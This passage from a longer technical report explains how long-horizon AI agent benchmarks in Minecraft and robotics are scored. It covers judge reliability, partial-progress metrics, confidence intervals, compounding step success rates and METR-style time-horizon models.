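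Zheng and colleagues made the test easier by leaving out ties, where the two attempts are nearly equal or both poor and people themselves find it hard to choose. Picking the better of two attempts is also different from deciding whether either one succeeded, because a judge could rank every pair correctly and still give high marks to failures.

In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues used 227 human ratings of single videos to measure the correlation between AutoEval's scores and people's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity. Between human judges, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.69, so AutoEval came fairly close to the level of agreement between two people.

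How well AutoEval appears to judge creativity depends heavily on the measure. It scored a perfect 100 for creativity in the paired test, the best of the six dimensions, but creativity had the lowest correlation of the six in the test of single videos.

### Wrong verdicts

An inventory count does not show whether the agent smelted its ingots or took them from a village chest. Either source is acceptable if the task is to obtain ingots, but if the task is to smelt them, counting ingots from the chest gives a false success. The same problem arises when researchers treat the final item as proof of every earlier step, since the agent may have skipped the mining and smelting. A log of what the agent smelted would show whether it made the ingots itself. A video judge might also detect the use of the chest, but only if a sampled frame shows it and the criteria mention smelting.

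A count at the end of an episode can also miss items that the agent has used. An agent that smelts two ingots and makes them into a sword finishes with no ingots, so it would fail a final test for two ingots. Tang and colleagues avoid this error by giving the reward as soon as the count first reaches the target. Frequent checks like those in *MineExplorer* also help, as long as the evaluator keeps the earlier result.

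Even constant inventory checks miss a success if the agent uses each item before getting the next. An agent that smelts one ingot, makes an iron shovel with it and then smelts another has produced two ingots but never held two at once. It would pass if the check used a running total of ingots produced. Running totals can also overcount, though. If an agent drops an ingot and picks it up again, the total of items picked up rises even though the agent has gained nothing.

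None of these counts reflects what the agent loses or damages along the way. An agent still passes if it collects its ingots but wears out its only pickaxe, burns the sticks it needed for the sword or loses most of its health. *MineExplorer*'s simulator reports health and hunger after every step, but none of its rule types uses them. Tang and colleagues' training reward accounts for lost materials and wrong products during work in menus, but their inventory test does not. In AutoEval, an agent that destroys the tree it was supposed to decorate gets a lower score for action control. That score is separate from task progress, so a researcher who reports only task progress may miss the damage.

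AutoEval can also apply the wrong standard if the task description is faulty, as in MCU's helmet-and-stone example, where "or" became "and". Under the scoring instructions, a task with parts joined by "and" gets the average of their scores, while one with parts joined by "or" gets the higher score. An agent that traded for the helmet and ignored the stone would get full marks under the original description but half under the altered one.

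Finally, a video judge can miss brief events. Taking a finished item out of the crafting grid takes only a click, which can fall between two frames 1.5 seconds apart. Afterwards, the only evidence may be a small icon in the inventory. Missing such events may contribute to AutoEval's low score on crafting, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the need for close attention to detail.

Models still make these errors when the images are closer together. Tang and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 4,674 moments from human play, half from before the player had finished a short task and half from after. They took the correct answers from the game's event and inventory records. Each model saw the instruction and five images from the last 0.8 seconds, a fifth of a second apart. GPT-4o judged 28% of the unfinished tasks to be finished and 33% of the finished ones to be unfinished. For the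 newer GPT-5.5, the rates were 20% and 24%. These figures are not error rates for AutoEval, because a judge that sees the whole attempt has more information.

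## Scoring a whole chain

Suppose an agent completes ten of the eleven atomic tasks in the chain, including smelting its two iron ingots, and then fails to craft the sword. Evaluators differ in how much credit they give such an attempt, and their choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

### Final success and partial progress

Minecraft benchmarks commonly report one or more of three scores. The evaluator sets *m* milestones for each attempt, and the agent reaches *r* of them.

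- The final success rate is the ordinary success rate, which gives no credit for partial progress.
- The milestone success rate is the average of *r*/*m* over all attempts.
- Pooled progress is the sum of every *r* divided by the sum of every *m*.

*MineExplorer* reports the final success rate and the milestone success rate. Tang and colleagues report the final success rate and pooled progress for LongBench, their set of 14 long tasks with 49 milestones that the agent never sees.

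In this invented example, two agents each attempt three tasks once. The milestones are the atomic tasks in the iron sword chain.

| | Milestones set | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Iron sword | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| **Final success rate** | | 67% | 0% |
| **Milestone success rate** | | 82% | 79% |
| **Pooled progress** | | 68% | 84% |

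On every task, Agent B stops one step before the end. It still has higher pooled progress than Agent A, because the sword task accounts for 11 of the 19 milestones and B gets much further on it. The milestone success rate weights each task equally, which puts A slightly ahead.

Both partial scores also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the chain into milestones. If each of the eleven cobblestones counted as a milestone, Agent A's pooled progress would fall from 68% to 45% and Agent B's would rise to 90%, with no change in what either agent did. The final success rate would stay the same, but it gives the same score to an agent that never finds a tree and one that drops the finished ingots into lava.

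Averaging over groups of tasks adds another set of weights. Tang and colleagues' overall LongBench success rate is the plain average of four group rates. Two groups have four tasks and two have three, so a task in a smaller group counts a third more than a task in a larger one.

### Counting consecutive steps

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) scores a simulated robot arm by how many instructions in a row it completes. The arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three coloured blocks. The test has 1,000 chains of five instructions each. In one chain, the arm has to open the drawer, push a block in, take it out again, stack it and close the drawer. The agent receives the next instruction only after the simulator's state shows that it has completed the current one, so the first failure ends the chain. Because the agent is given the steps, CALVIN tests how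 well it carries them out rather than how well it plans.

Researchers report the share of chains in which the agent completed at least one, two, three, four and all five instructions. *MAST-VLA* (2026) explains that these five shares add up to the average number of instructions completed per chain. Mees and colleagues' best baseline completed at least one instruction in 48.9% of chains, two in 12.9%, three in 2.6%, four in 0.5% and all five in 0.08%, for an average of 0.65. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) reports shares of 99.5%, 96.3%, 91.7%, 86.8% and 77.9%, for an average of 4.52.

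Like an average number of logs, the average number of instructions completed doesn't show how the successes were spread. The separate shares show this, but they don't show how hard the later instructions are, because an agent that fails the second instruction never gets to try the remaining three.

### Testing one step after an expert has done the rest

*ALFRED* (2019) tests agents in simulated homes on tasks such as putting a hot slice of potato on the counter. When the episode ends, the evaluator checks the room for that task's four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four and gets 50% for partial progress. Because only the final state counts, an agent gets no credit for a condition it met and later undid.

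A low partial score can come from behaviour that has little to do with the task. One model that received no instructions completed no validation tasks in familiar rooms, but it met 5.9% of the conditions by handling objects that had appeared in its training.

When an agent fails late in a chain, neither score shows whether the step was too hard or the agent's own earlier steps had left the room in a bad state. To separate the two, ALFRED also tests single sub-goals by replaying an expert's actions up to the chosen sub-goal and then handing control to the agent. In familiar rooms, its model with progress tracking scored 85% on heating an object, 51% on going to a place and 32% on picking something up. The model averaged 68% over eight kinds of sub-goal but only 2.1% on whole tasks, with both figures marked down for long routes. In unfamiliar rooms, it averaged 46% on sub-goals and scored zero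 on whole tasks.

The replay removes damage from the agent's earlier steps, but it may also make the next step easier than in a real attempt, where an agent can finish a step facing the wrong way or holding the wrong object. Mees and colleagues' results show how much the starting position can matter. A version of their baseline with a touch sensor succeeded at 54.2% of single tasks when it started from the first moment of a human demonstration, but it completed the first instruction of a chain in only 28.5% of cases when it started from a neutral pose. The mix of tasks also differed, but Mees and colleagues suggest that the agent was relying on the arm's starting pose to tell which task to do.

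Researchers still use the replay test. *DAIL* (2025) applies it to only one kind of sub-goal, going to a described place, because the paper is about control rather than planning.

### Combining the rates of separate achievements

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. For each one, Hafner measures the percentage of training episodes in which the agent achieved it at least once. He then combines the 22 percentages *s₁* to *s₂₂* by a geometric mean:

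*S* = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + *sᵢ*) ) − 1

Adding 1 to each percentage prevents a single zero from reducing the whole score to zero. The logarithm makes rare achievements count for more. Hafner reasons that collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is real progress, while collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90% is not. The diamond improvement adds ln(2/1) = 0.69 to the sum, and the wood improvement adds ln(96/91) = 0.05, about a thirteenth as much.

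The effect on an agent's overall score is large. Suppose one agent gets the same 11 achievements in every episode and never gets the others, while another has a 50% chance at all 22. Both average 11 achievements per episode, but the first has a Crafter score of 9% and the second has 50%. The score therefore measures the range of things an agent can sometimes do, which is a poor guide to whether it can finish a particular chain when asked.

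Not all papers that use the game use this score. *CrafterDojo* (2025) keeps Hafner's formula, but *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) reports the plain share of the 22 achievements that an agent gets before it dies or uses up 2,000 actions, compared with up to 10,000 steps in Hafner's episodes. The specialist and the generalist would both score 50% by the plain share, so percentages from the two papers can't be compared.

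### One try, any try or every try

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can behave very differently. One might always succeed in worlds with a forest nearby and always fail elsewhere, while the other might succeed half the time in every world. To tell them apart, researchers have to run each agent several times in the same world.

If *p* is the agent's chance of success in a given world and its tries are independent, its chance of succeeding in at least one of *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding in all of them is *p*^*k*. Averaged over worlds, with three tries in each, the two agents come out like this:

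| | One try | Any of three | All of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds in half the worlds, never in the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half the time in every world | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Success in any of *k* tries is a sensible measure if a failed attempt does little harm and someone can tell which attempt worked. Success in all *k* is better if every failure matters. Both measures require each try to start from a fresh copy of the world. When a harness retries a step within an episode, the agent has less time left and continues in a world that its failure may have changed.

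Published figures rarely allow this calculation. Li and colleagues start every attempt in a new random world, which is good for measuring the average but means that no world is repeated. Tang and colleagues ran 20 short tasks three times each, including five crafting tasks, and HiSTEVE scored 66.7% on crafting. That matches ten successes in 15 attempts, but the total doesn't show how the successes were spread across the tasks. If the agent succeeded twice at each task, the share of tasks it passed all three times was 0%. If it passed three tasks every time, a fourth once and the last never, that share was 60%.

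A model can have a stable average success rate while succeeding at different tasks in each run. *MineExplorer* repeated its full evaluation of two models three times and found little variation in their success rates, but this does not show whether they succeeded at the same tasks each time. Testing many situations once each has the same limitation. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a robot controller once on each of 10,030 variations of a set of tasks and notes that the resulting 80% success rate cannot show how stable the controller is on any one of them. The output files happened to contain more than one record for 101 tasks, and for three of these the records disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded.

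### How far apart two agents have to be

In the Optimus-2 results, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 56.52% for the iron sword, or 26 successes in 46 attempts. Two decimal places are far more precise than 46 attempts can support.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. With an observed rate *s* in *n* attempts, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

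( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For the sword, this gives 0.560 ± 0.138, or about 42% to 70%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true rate. The calculation assumes independent attempts, which is reasonable when each starts in a new random world.

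Among the 16 iron items, the hoe has the best rate, at 56.60%, and the bucket has the worst, at 45.10%. The bucket's interval, 32% to 59%, includes the hoe's rate, so the table doesn't show that a bucket is harder to make than a hoe.

If two agents each made 46 attempts and succeeded a little over half the time, their success rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the true rates were 55% and 60%, researchers would need about 1,500 attempts per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to ten minutes per sword, that is up to 250 hours of play per agent.

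Pooling similar tasks gives a more precise estimate of an agent's success rate. Optimus-2 succeeded in 34 of 364 attempts at the six gold items, which gives an interval of about 7% to 13%. Li and colleagues report success rates of 9% for Optimus-2 and 8% for Optimus-1 on this group, too close to show which agent is better. On iron items, Optimus-2 succeeded 53% of the time and Optimus-1 46%. Optimus-2 made 775 attempts at these items, and if Optimus-1 made a similar number, the seven-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

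With a single run per task, as in LiveCraft, one success gives an interval from 21% to 100%.

Running both agents in the same worlds makes a comparison more sensitive, because neither can gain from an easier set. *EmbodiedSkills* does this with its CALVIN chains. At one preset point in each chain, the full system predicts the results of several possible actions and picks one, while the comparison version always takes the first. The full system finished 779 of the 1,000 chains and the comparison version 771. If the full system finished every chain that the comparison version did, plus eight more, that would be fairly strong evidence that it is better. If it finished 108 chains that the comparison version failed, but failed 100 that the comparison version finished, the gap would be noise. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers need to publish the result for each chain.

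These intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. *RoboSeed* compares robot controllers built on language models of different sizes, with 10,000 episodes for each. The largest model scored 83.8% and a smaller one 85.5%, a gap wider than the sampling error of about one point. But each controller was trained only once, and another run with the same settings might have reversed the order. *RoboSeed* therefore draws no general conclusion about which size is better.

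### When slowness counts as failure

The time limit alone can change an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent can always make an iron sword given enough time, taking nine minutes in half its attempts and eleven in the other half. Its success rate is 50% with a ten-minute limit and 100% with a twelve-minute limit.

The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the time budget. According to *MAST-VLA*, CALVIN allows 360 steps for each instruction, or 12 seconds at the arm's 30 actions a second, so a slow start takes no time from later instructions. In the Minecraft tests, one budget covers the whole chain, so an agent that spends eight minutes looking for a tree has two minutes left for everything else. It may then run out of time at the iron ore, and the evaluator will record a mining failure even if the agent can mine well.

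Some budgets limit mistakes as well as steps. ALFRED ends an episode after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall. An agent that makes many mistakes can therefore fail a task that it would otherwise have finished well within the step limit.

Researchers can include speed in the score instead of leaving it to the cut-off. If the expert took *E* actions and the agent took *A*, *ALFRED* multiplies the agent's score by *E*/max(*E*, *A*). Human participants completed 91.0% of the tasks, and this adjustment lowers their score to 85.8%. However, the adjusted score doesn't distinguish slow agents from unreliable ones. An agent that always succeeds but takes twice as many actions as the expert gets 50%, the same as an agent that matches the expert's pace but fails half the time.

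Average completion times have a similar problem, because researchers must decide how to count failures. *MineExplorer* counts each failure as the full 1,800 steps in one of its averages. This gives Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 1,091 steps, almost all of which comes from failures, so the figure mostly restates the success rate. Leaving failures out can instead make a much weaker model look faster. Qwen3-VL-235B then averages 11 steps, against 73 for Claude Opus 4.6, because it succeeded only at tasks that take a few steps.

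A more informative record gives the finishing time of every successful attempt. Readers can then work out the success rate for any shorter time budget, provided the agent would have played the same way under it. They can't work out the rate for a longer budget, because the unfinished attempts have no finishing time.

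## How step success rates combine

An agent finishes a chain only if it finishes every step, so its success rate on the whole chain can be much lower than its success rate on any one step. One rule for combining the steps' success rates is always exact, but it requires data that few Minecraft benchmarks publish. A simpler rule requires only one number per agent, but it fits the Minecraft results badly.

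### The product rule

Conditional step success is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the steps before it have succeeded. If *qᵢ* is the conditional success of step *i*, then for a chain of *n* steps:

P(chain succeeds) = *q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₙ*

Suppose 80 of 100 attempts produce a wooden pickaxe, and 60 of those 80 go on to produce a stone one. Multiplying the two success rates gives 80/100 × 60/80 = 60/100, the share of attempts that completed both steps. The 80s cancel, so the multiplication works even if the steps differ in difficulty or affect one another. A retry that works within the budget counts as a success. Every successful attempt must pass through every step, so the multiplication no longer works if an agent skips steps by taking its iron ingots from a village chest.

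The published results for CALVIN, the robot-arm benchmark, include the shares needed to calculate conditional success rates. Each rate is the share of chains that completed an instruction divided by the share that reached it.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, 2021 | 48.9% | 26% | 20% | 19% | 16% | 0.08% |
| *EmbodiedSkills*, 2026 | 99.5% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 77.9% |

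Both systems became less reliable as the chain went on, perhaps because the arm starts each instruction wherever it ended the last one. If the 2021 baseline had succeeded as often on every instruction as on the first, it would have finished 2.8% of the chains, 35 times the actual figure.

Conditional rates can also show where two players differ. In the diamond pickaxe test by Baker and colleagues, the agent and the human players each found diamonds roughly one time in four once they had an iron pickaxe. Once they had diamonds, people made the diamond pickaxe 80% of the time and the agent about 13% of the time.

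### Equal and independent steps

If every step has the same success rate *p*, and earlier steps have no effect on later ones, the product becomes *pⁿ*. This simple model also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt, unless *p* already includes retries. To find the length at which success falls to a level *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success per step | 5 steps | 12 steps | 20 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
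|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 28% | 12% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 54% | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 82% | 69 steps |

Small improvements in *p* near 100% greatly increase the chance of finishing a long chain. Raising *p* from 95% to 99% more than doubles success over 20 steps. When failures are rare, the chain length at which success falls to 50% is about 0.69 divided by the per-step failure rate, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles that length. An agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each step to finish 20 steps 90% of the time.

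The model can overestimate or underestimate a chain's success rate, depending on which assumption fails. If eleven steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the average is 94.9%. The model predicts 53% for the chain from that average, but the product of the actual rates is 45%. For a given average, the product is highest when all steps have the same success rate, so one hard step makes the model overestimate the chain's success.

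Differences between worlds have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of all worlds and at 80% in the other half. Its average success rate on the first step is 89.5%, which would give 26% for a 12-step chain if every world had that rate. The actual rate is 48%, because almost all the successes come from the easy worlds. The success rate on each step, among attempts that reach it, rises from 89.5% on the first step to 97% on the twelfth. It rises because most attempts in the hard worlds have failed by then, not because the agent has improved or the steps have become easier.

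### What the Optimus-2 results show about steps

Li and colleagues define a long-horizon task as a sequence that fails if any of its atomic tasks fails, which is the case the product rule describes. For each of their 67 tasks, they publish the number of sub-goals, the success rate and the number of attempts, but not the success rates of individual steps. Readers can only calculate the *p* that would produce each result if every step were equally likely to succeed.

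| Task | Sub-goals | Successes | Success rate | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone sword | 8 | 42 of 44 | 95.45% | 99.4% |
| Iron sword | 12 | 26 of 46 | 56.52% | 95.4% |
| Diamond sword | 15 | 4 of 36 | 11.11% | 86.4% |
| Golden sword | 16 | 5 of 61 | 8.20% | 85.5% |
| Compass | 23 | 19 of 67 | 28.36% | 94.7% |

If one value of *p* described the agent, the last column would be roughly constant. At the stone sword's 99.4%, the agent would complete a chain of 12 sub-goals about 93% of the time. The iron sword takes 12 sub-goals, but Optimus-2 made it in only 57% of attempts.

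Dividing the two success rates gives 56.52 / 95.45 = 59%, which suggests that an agent able to make a stone sword would complete the added iron stage about 59% of the time. Most of the failures probably come from finding and mining the ore, since crafting and smelting are single commands for this agent. The other iron items have similar success rates, as one would expect if they all depended on the same difficult step.

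The 59% is only an estimate, because it uses the success rate for a stone sword, while an iron sword requires a stone pickaxe and a furnace. Using their success rates instead gives 58% and 60%. The agent also had more time to make the iron sword than the stone one. Sampling error matters more, since the iron sword's 95% interval alone would put the ratio anywhere from about 44% to 73%. With small samples, the same division can even give a success rate above 100%. Optimus-2 made a crafting table in 40 of 43 attempts and a wooden pickaxe, which requires the table, in 30 of 30, so the ratio is 108%.

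A proper estimate would use one set of attempts and record how many reached each milestone. It would then calculate what share of the attempts that reached both a stone pickaxe and a furnace went on to make the sword.

The number of sub-goals can have little effect on the success rate. Optimus-2 succeeded more than three times as often on the compass as on the golden sword, even though the compass has seven more sub-goals. If each compass step had the golden sword's implied success rate of 85.5%, the overall rate for the compass would be less than 3%, a tenth of the actual figure.

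Both items require an iron pickaxe, which Optimus-2 made in 56% of attempts. Once it had the pickaxe, it finished the compass about half the time and the golden sword about 15% of the time, by the same rough division. The items differ mainly in their materials. Besides iron, a compass needs one unit of redstone, and one block of redstone ore yields several. The sword needs two gold ingots, and gold ore is scarcer. Human players also did worse on gold tasks, completing 17% of them compared with 33% of redstone tasks under the same time limit.

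The amount of gold a task requires seems to affect success less than whether the agent finds any. Optimus-2 obtained a single gold ingot in 6 of 62 attempts (about 10%) and made a golden chestplate, which takes eight ingots, in 4 of 40 (10%). If each ingot carried an independent risk of failure, the chestplate's success rate would be far lower than the single ingot's. An agent that has reached gold ore probably has a good chance of getting more, so the number of steps in a plan is a poor estimate of the number of separate obstacles.

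Optimus-2 made iron leggings in 3 of 35 attempts (8.57%) and an iron chestplate in 25 of 57 (43.86%). Materials don't explain the gap, because the leggings take seven ingots and the chestplate eight, and both have 14 sub-goals. The gap is too large to put down to chance, and Li and colleagues do not explain it. There may be a mistake in the table, since the leggings' figures look like those for diamond armour, which has success rates of 5% to 13% from 33 to 40 attempts. The table does contain at least one error, because it gives the iron helmet a success rate of 47.46% over 56 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 56 produces that percentage.

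### Linked tasks in MineExplorer

*MineExplorer* shows the effect of chain length more directly, because it tests the same agents on one, two, three and four linked atomic tasks, which it calls hops. To test exploration without also testing knowledge of the game's peculiar rules, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether someone who had never played Minecraft could work out what to do in each of 3,382 atomic tasks from MCU. The judge's instructions count mining ore and using a furnace as common sense because they have real-life counterparts, but exclude crafting a piston and building a nether portal. The screening left 1,497 tasks.

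For each new test, the task-writing agents received ten atomic steps at random and chose one to four that fitted together. The prerequisites they left out of the instruction include getting the tool for a job, but not walking to a visible target. Of the 813 tasks that passed the human check, 260 have one hop, 254 have two, 145 have three and 154 have four.

*MineExplorer* also gives each task a difficulty score based on 14 abilities. Five concern perception, such as keeping track of the inventory. Three concern reasoning, such as inferring cause and effect, and six are kinds of action, such as jumping. A language model lists the abilities that each atomic task cannot do without. The score is:

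*d* = ‖Φᵀ*B*‖ / √(|*V*| × |*C*|)

Here |*V*| is the number of atomic tasks and |*C*| is 14. Φ is a grid with a row for each atomic task and a column for each ability, with a 1 where the task requires the ability and a 0 elsewhere. *B* is a grid of dependencies, with a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if task *i* is task *j* itself or a direct or indirect prerequisite of it. Multiplying the two grids gives, for each task and ability, the number of tasks that require that ability among the task itself and all its prerequisites. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares of these counts.

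Suppose two atomic tasks each require the same three abilities. If the second depends on the first, the counts are 1, 1, 1 for the first task and 2, 2, 2 for the second. The squares add up to 15, so *d* = √(15/28) = 0.73. If the tasks are unrelated, every count is 1 and *d* = √(6/28) = 0.46, the same score as for one such task alone. The score therefore rises with the depth of the dependencies but doesn't account for extra unrelated work. Yet an agent that succeeds at each of two unrelated tasks 80% of the time would complete both only 64% of the time. The score also leaves out scarcity and distance, although the Optimus-2 results suggest that scarcity can matter more than the number of steps.

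Even so, success rates fall as the score rises, by around 50% for most models between the easiest and hardest tasks. The number of hops gives a clearer test of the simple model, because an agent's success rate on one-hop tasks can serve as *p*.

| Hops | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Predicted by *pⁿ* | GPT-5.4 | Predicted by *pⁿ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 77.7% | | 40.4% | |
| 2 | 254 | 32.7% | 60.4% | 10.2% | 16.3% |
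| 3 | 145 | 20.7% | 46.9% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 154 | 12.3% | 36.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 553 | 23.9% | 50.2% | 7.6% | 10.0% |

The last row weights each prediction by the number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 18 models tested, completed less than half as many multi-hop tasks as predicted. GPT-5.4 came much closer to the number predicted for it, but partly by coincidence.

The milestone rates for two-hop tasks can be used to estimate how often each step succeeds. The 254 tasks have two milestones each, or 508 in all. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 288 of these milestones (56.69%) and completed the final goal in 83 tasks. If it did the steps in order, the other 205 milestones were all first steps, so it completed the first step in 81% of the tasks and the second in 40% of those. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 70% for the first step and 15% for the second.

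GPT-5.4 did much better on first steps than on one-hop tasks, where it scored 40%, and much worse on second steps, so the two errors in the simple model partly cancel. The first steps seem to be easy, since even Qwen3-VL-235B completed 47% of them but only 27% of the one-hop tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed first steps about as often as one-hop tasks, so its whole shortfall on two-hop tasks comes from the second step.

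*MineExplorer* attributes the sharp drop to hidden prerequisites. One-hop tasks have none, so an agent can pursue the stated goal directly. In a multi-hop task, it must also work out what else the goal requires, an ability that the one-hop success rate doesn't measure. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this explanation. Its success rate on two-hop tasks is 42% of its one-hop rate, while each further hop reduces the rate only to about 60% of its previous level.

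The milestone figures fit less well with the explanation that the agent overlooks a prerequisite. Such an agent should fail at the first step, but Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed the first step and failed at the second. It may sometimes have completed the first step by luck, since an agent can satisfy the rule for finding an object just by turning in the right direction. But when people sorted the model's failed milestones by cause, navigation errors were the most common, and mistaking the goal accounted for only about 10%.

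Agents can also fail at prerequisites that the instruction states explicitly. In one of the benchmark's sample runs, the instruction is to mine coal and then trade with a villager for an iron helmet. Claude Opus 4.6 started on the coal after about two seconds, but failed to collect it, wandered off and got lost.

Unstated prerequisites may therefore explain part of the shortfall, but the final steps may also be harder in themselves. Researchers could separate these two explanations by running the same tasks with every step written into the instruction.

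### Failure per minute instead of per step

Many tasks outside games have no agreed list of steps. The research organisation METR instead measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

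Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then halves over each equal stretch of task length, like the amount of a radioactive substance. If *T* is the 50% time horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

This model assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, so it is *pⁿ* with minutes in place of steps. Nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, because a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute ones. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The length for 99% should be about a seventieth of that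 horizon.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, while a constant rate predicts about three times as long.

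People's results were much further from the constant-rate prediction. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, and at more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Ord predicts 6.25% for the 12-hour tasks by halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, but under a constant failure rate, each doubling squares the success rate. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is 0.4%, and the gap is much larger than he thought. The gap may exist because people are better at correcting their mistakes, or because the data mix skilled and less skilled people.

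In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve to the same data:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The number *λ* sets the time scale. A *k* of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a smaller *k* gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and the estimate for every model was clearly below 1. With a *k* of 0.6, an agent would succeed at 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate. It would do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, which agrees with METR's low 80% horizons.

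A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable during a task. In the earlier example with easy and hard worlds, step success rose although the agent didn't change, and Ord warned in a footnote to his original paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same METR-style curve can come from tasks on which the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

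Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant within every task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. This holds however much the tasks vary, provided long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. Zhao applied a test based on this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. For several of the most capable models, the results pointed to a rising one.

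That conclusion also assumes that the first half hour of a long task is as hard as the same half hour set as a task of its own. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains, eight times each as a 24-step task and eight times each as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, although those steps and their correct answers were identical in both.

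A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop when the length went from 48 to 96 steps. Further tests suggested that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the effect in both models. Whatever the cause, success rates measured on short tasks overestimated success on the same steps in a long task. Squaring Qwen3-8B's 87% on the short version predicts that it would get all 48 steps right in 76% of runs, but Zhao's figures imply that it did so in 22% at most.

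Arithmetic in a single written answer is very different from playing Minecraft, but using one-hop success rates to predict four-hop ones relies on the same assumption, that *p* depends only on the step itself.

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that assumes no special effects, so that researchers can look for departures from it. They cite three: coding agents show warning signs before they fail, their failures cluster at a particular stage of the work, and some long runs collapse while others go well.

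These findings are evidence against different assumptions of the model. If failures cluster at one stage, the steps are not equally likely to succeed, but they could still be independent. For example, iron ore can be the hard part of every iron task. Warning signs before a failure are better evidence of dependence, because they mean the risk at one step varies with what happened earlier in the run. However, the runs with warning signs may just be the ones with harder tasks.

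The third departure comes from Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. The paper reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear link to the model running out of room for its history. A value of *p* chosen to match such an agent's average result would overstate the risk in the good runs and badly understate it once a collapse had begun.

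## How one failure damages later steps

A step can succeed and still spoil the steps after it. Suppose an agent sets out to make an iron sword with three logs, the fewest that will do. After making the crafting table and both pickaxes, it has one plank and four sticks left. It burns all four sticks in the furnace, which is just enough fuel to smelt its two pieces of iron ore. The smelting step passes an inventory check because the agent has two ingots. But the sword also takes a stick, and the agent has none. Making more takes two planks, and it has only one, so it has to leave the mine and find another tree. If it had burned the plank and one stick instead, it would have had three sticks left.

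An evaluator who looked only at conditional step success would see a failure to craft the sword, although the agent made its mistake while smelting. A failed step can harm later ones through the agent's inventory, what is on the screen, the time left, or a wrong belief about what the agent has already done.

### Missing items and broken tools

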